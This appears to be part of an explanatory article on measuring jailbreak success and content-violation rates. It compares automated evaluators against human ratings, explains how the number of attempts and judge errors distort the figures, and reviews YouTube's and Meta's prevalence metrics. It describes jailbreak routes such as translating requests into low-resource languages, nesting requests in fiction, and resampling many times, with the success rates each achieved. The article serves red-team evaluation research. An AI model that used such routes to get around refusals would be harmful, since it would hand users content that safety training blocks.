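To test the evaluator, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies from four models to requests altered by 17 jailbreaks. They rescaled each reply's median rating to run from 0 to 1 and compared it with the scores of several automated evaluators. In the table, a positive average error means that the evaluator scored jailbreaks as more effective than people did. Ranking agreement measures how closely the evaluator's ranking of jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and a negative value means that the order tended to be reversed.

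| Evaluator | Output | Average error | Ranking agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | Pass/fail | +0.484 | −0.39 |
| Language model asked whether the reply refuses | Pass/fail | +0.354 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 Judge | Graded | +0.208 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | Graded | +0.152 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation flag | Pass/fail | −0.161 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | Pass/fail | +0.013 | 0.82 |
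| StrongREJECT with rubric | Graded | +0.012 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | Graded | −0.023 | 0.90 |

The disagreement at the top of the table is nearly half the scale, but grading explains little of it. HarmBench's pass/fail classifier was almost as accurate as StrongREJECT on average, while two graded judges overstated success considerably. What the evaluator looks for seems to matter more. The results were mixed even on replies that people rated at least partly harmful, where grading should help most. The average size of the error was 0.196 for the StrongREJECT rubric, 0.239 for HarmBench and 0.244 for StrongREJECT's small trained model.

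The overstatement arises partly because jailbreaks can make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers forbidden requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at getting other models to answer tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. A count of non-refusals includes many of these poor answers as successes.

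StrongREJECT's score measures how useful an answer is to the person asking, which isn't the same as severity. In the locked-car example, it should score the complete guide in E higher than the partial instructions in D. But complete guides to breaking into a car and to building a bomb could both score 1.

### Cutting a graded score into pass/fail

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) turned the StrongREJECT rubric back into a pass/fail test by counting scores above 0.5 as successes. A reply rated 3 for both specificity and convincingness scores exactly 0.5, so it doesn't count as a success, though it would if the threshold were "0.5 or above".

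The cutoff can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose every reply from one model scores 0.5, while 40% of another model's replies score 1 and the rest score 0. The first model has the higher average score (0.5 versus 0.4), but the second has the higher success rate (40% versus 0%).

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight jailbreaks on three small models with 50 requests each. They judged the replies with a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier and the StrongREJECT rubric applied by the language model Qwen3-30B. Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong succeeded 96.0% of the time by phrase search, 62.7% by classifier and 2.7% by rubric. This jailbreak ranked first of the eight on the first two measures and last on the third. In 31 of its 50 final answers, one model only translated the request back into English.

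The classifier didn't always count more successes than the rubric. For DeepInception, a jailbreak that wraps the request in layers of science fiction, the classifier gave a success rate of 0% and the rubric gave 37.3%. A single correction factor therefore can't convert one success rate into the other. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check the Qwen3 judge against independent human labels, so the rubric's figures aren't necessarily correct.

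The choice of judge model explains only part of such differences. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran six evaluators on the same underlying model and still found that their agreement with human labels varied widely. The two strongest evaluators broke the judgement into parts. StrongREJECT separates refusal from the quality of the answer, and JADES splits the harmful request into smaller criteria.

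### One attempt or hundreds

A violation rate also depends on how many times the tester tries. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p$ = 1%, this is about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an established rival, GCG. But they generated 392 replies per request with their own method and chose the one that a scoring model rated highest, while they generated only one reply per request with GCG. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is more effective.

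Two models with the same violation rate on single attempts can also differ greatly over many attempts. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of breaking the rule each time it answers any prompt, while another always breaks it on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. After 100 attempts at each prompt, the first model will have broken the rule at least once on about 63% of prompts, and the second on only 1%.

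Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they repeated the 2023 experiment with many more samples and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. It rose because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

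Repeating an unaltered request many times can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to the same model and measured success with a rubric, a classifier and a phrase search. With one attempt each, no request succeeded under any of the three measures. With 100 attempts each at an ordinary temperature, 50% of the requests succeeded under the rubric, 80% under the classifier and 100% under the phrase search. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%.

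The right number of attempts depends on whether the test is meant to show what an ordinary user is likely to see, which takes one attempt, or what a persistent attacker might get, which takes many. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, which shows both.

### Errors in the judge and the test

A judge's mistakes can create a difference between two equally safe systems. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

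$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true violation rate, TPR is the share of real violations that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But it makes more false alarms and fewer misses on one system than on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

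False alarms matter even more when violations are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of other replies. Model X's true rate of 1.0% is then measured as about 2.9%, and model Y's 0.4% as about 2.4%. X commits violations two and a half times as often as Y, but its measured rate is only about 20% higher. A developer who knows both of the judge's error rates for each model can correct for this by solving the equation for $\alpha$.

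The prompts can distort the count too. One test set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which few policies would forbid. They judged that only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy if a model complied. Duplicates also give some harms unintended extra weight. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular set, ask for instructions for making a bomb.

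Tests that use only harmful prompts also miss some violations. Hu and colleagues found that in some cases where a reply was more severe than its prompt, the prompt was harmless and drew out harmful detail that nobody had requested.

### How YouTube and Meta count

Large platforms face the same problem with posts and videos, and two of their best-known measures are pass/fail. YouTube's violative view rate estimates the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. Reviewers check a sample of viewed videos and decide whether each one breaks the rules. The rate excludes spam and livestreams, except livestreams that later became ordinary videos. YouTube publishes a 95% confidence interval, which doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes.

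When it first published the measure, YouTube (2021) put the rate at 0.16% to 0.18% of views, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. The NZ Herald pointed out at the time that the figure relied on YouTube's own rulings and had no independent audit. If YouTube judged fewer videos to be violations, the rate could fall without any change in what people watched.

Meta's equivalent is prevalence, the estimated share of content views on Facebook or Instagram that go to violating content. Meta publishes a separate figure for each type of violation. The latest figures in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) include these changes:

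| Type of content | Platform | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content | Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content | Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

Meta credits the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement and blames the rises on events in the world.

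Both measures weight violations by views, so a violating video with a million views counts a million times as much as one with a single view. They reflect how many people a violation reached but not how badly it affected them, because neither weights by severity. YouTube's reviewers consider severity when a video breaks several rules, but only to choose which reason for removal to record. Meta at least reports categories separately, so a fall in nudity doesn't hide a rise in graphic violence.

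Changes to the rules or the measurement can move these figures as much as changes in the content. In its list of reporting changes, YouTube attributes a slight increase in the violative view rate to its tightening of online gambling rules in early 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise because measurement had improved, although views of such content had not increased. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes further increases largely to changes in how reviewers worked, including better training.

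Some violations never enter the count. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* measures the prevalence of bullying using only cases that reviewers can recognise without deeper understanding of the context. An insult that only the victim's classmates would understand therefore isn't counted, however much harm it does.

### Which numbers to read together

The violation rate, average severity and total severity are linked:

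$$\text{total severity per reply} = \text{violation rate} \times \text{average severity per violation}.$$

Average severity can therefore fall while total severity rises. With weights of 1 for mild violations and 3 for severe ones, model Y's four severe violations have an average severity of 3 and a total of 12. If Y also starts committing ten mild violations, the average falls to 1.6, but the total rises to 22. This is why it helps that Yuan and colleagues report both the share of replies from OpenAI's models that are safe and the severity of the unsafe ones, along with a severity breakdown for all replies.

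Two numbers are harder to combine when they come from different scorers. *SEDATE* (2026), which tests a way to make language models safer across languages, reports an average cost from Safe RLHF's cost model and the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 labels unsafe. Reporting both helps because very safe replies can offset violations in the average cost but not in the unsafe rate. But if the two figures disagree, the cause could be the different scorers rather than the difference between graded and pass/fail counting.

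A low violation rate also needs to be reported with a measure of over-refusal, since a chatbot that refuses everything has no violations. Meta now publishes a comparable figure called enforcement precision, the share of its removals that were correct. It averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

| Number | Read it with |
|---|---|
| Violation rate | The number of violations at each severity level |
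| Average severity of violations | The violation rate |
| Severity-weighted total | The weights, and the number of severe violations behind it |
| Average cost per episode | The share of episodes with a violation, and the longest violation |
| Attack success rate | The number of attempts per request, and the rule for success |
| Rate measured by an automated judge | The judge's misses and false alarms on that system |
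| Low violation rate | The refusal rate on harmless requests |
| Change in a rate over time | Any change in the rules, the scorer or the reviewers |

Nguyen and colleagues warn that merging such figures into one score hides what each contributes. No study discussed here establishes how many mild violations equal a severe one, so anyone who combines the counts must choose the weights. If testers publish the count at each level, as in the example of 10 mild and 4 severe violations, readers can apply their own weights.
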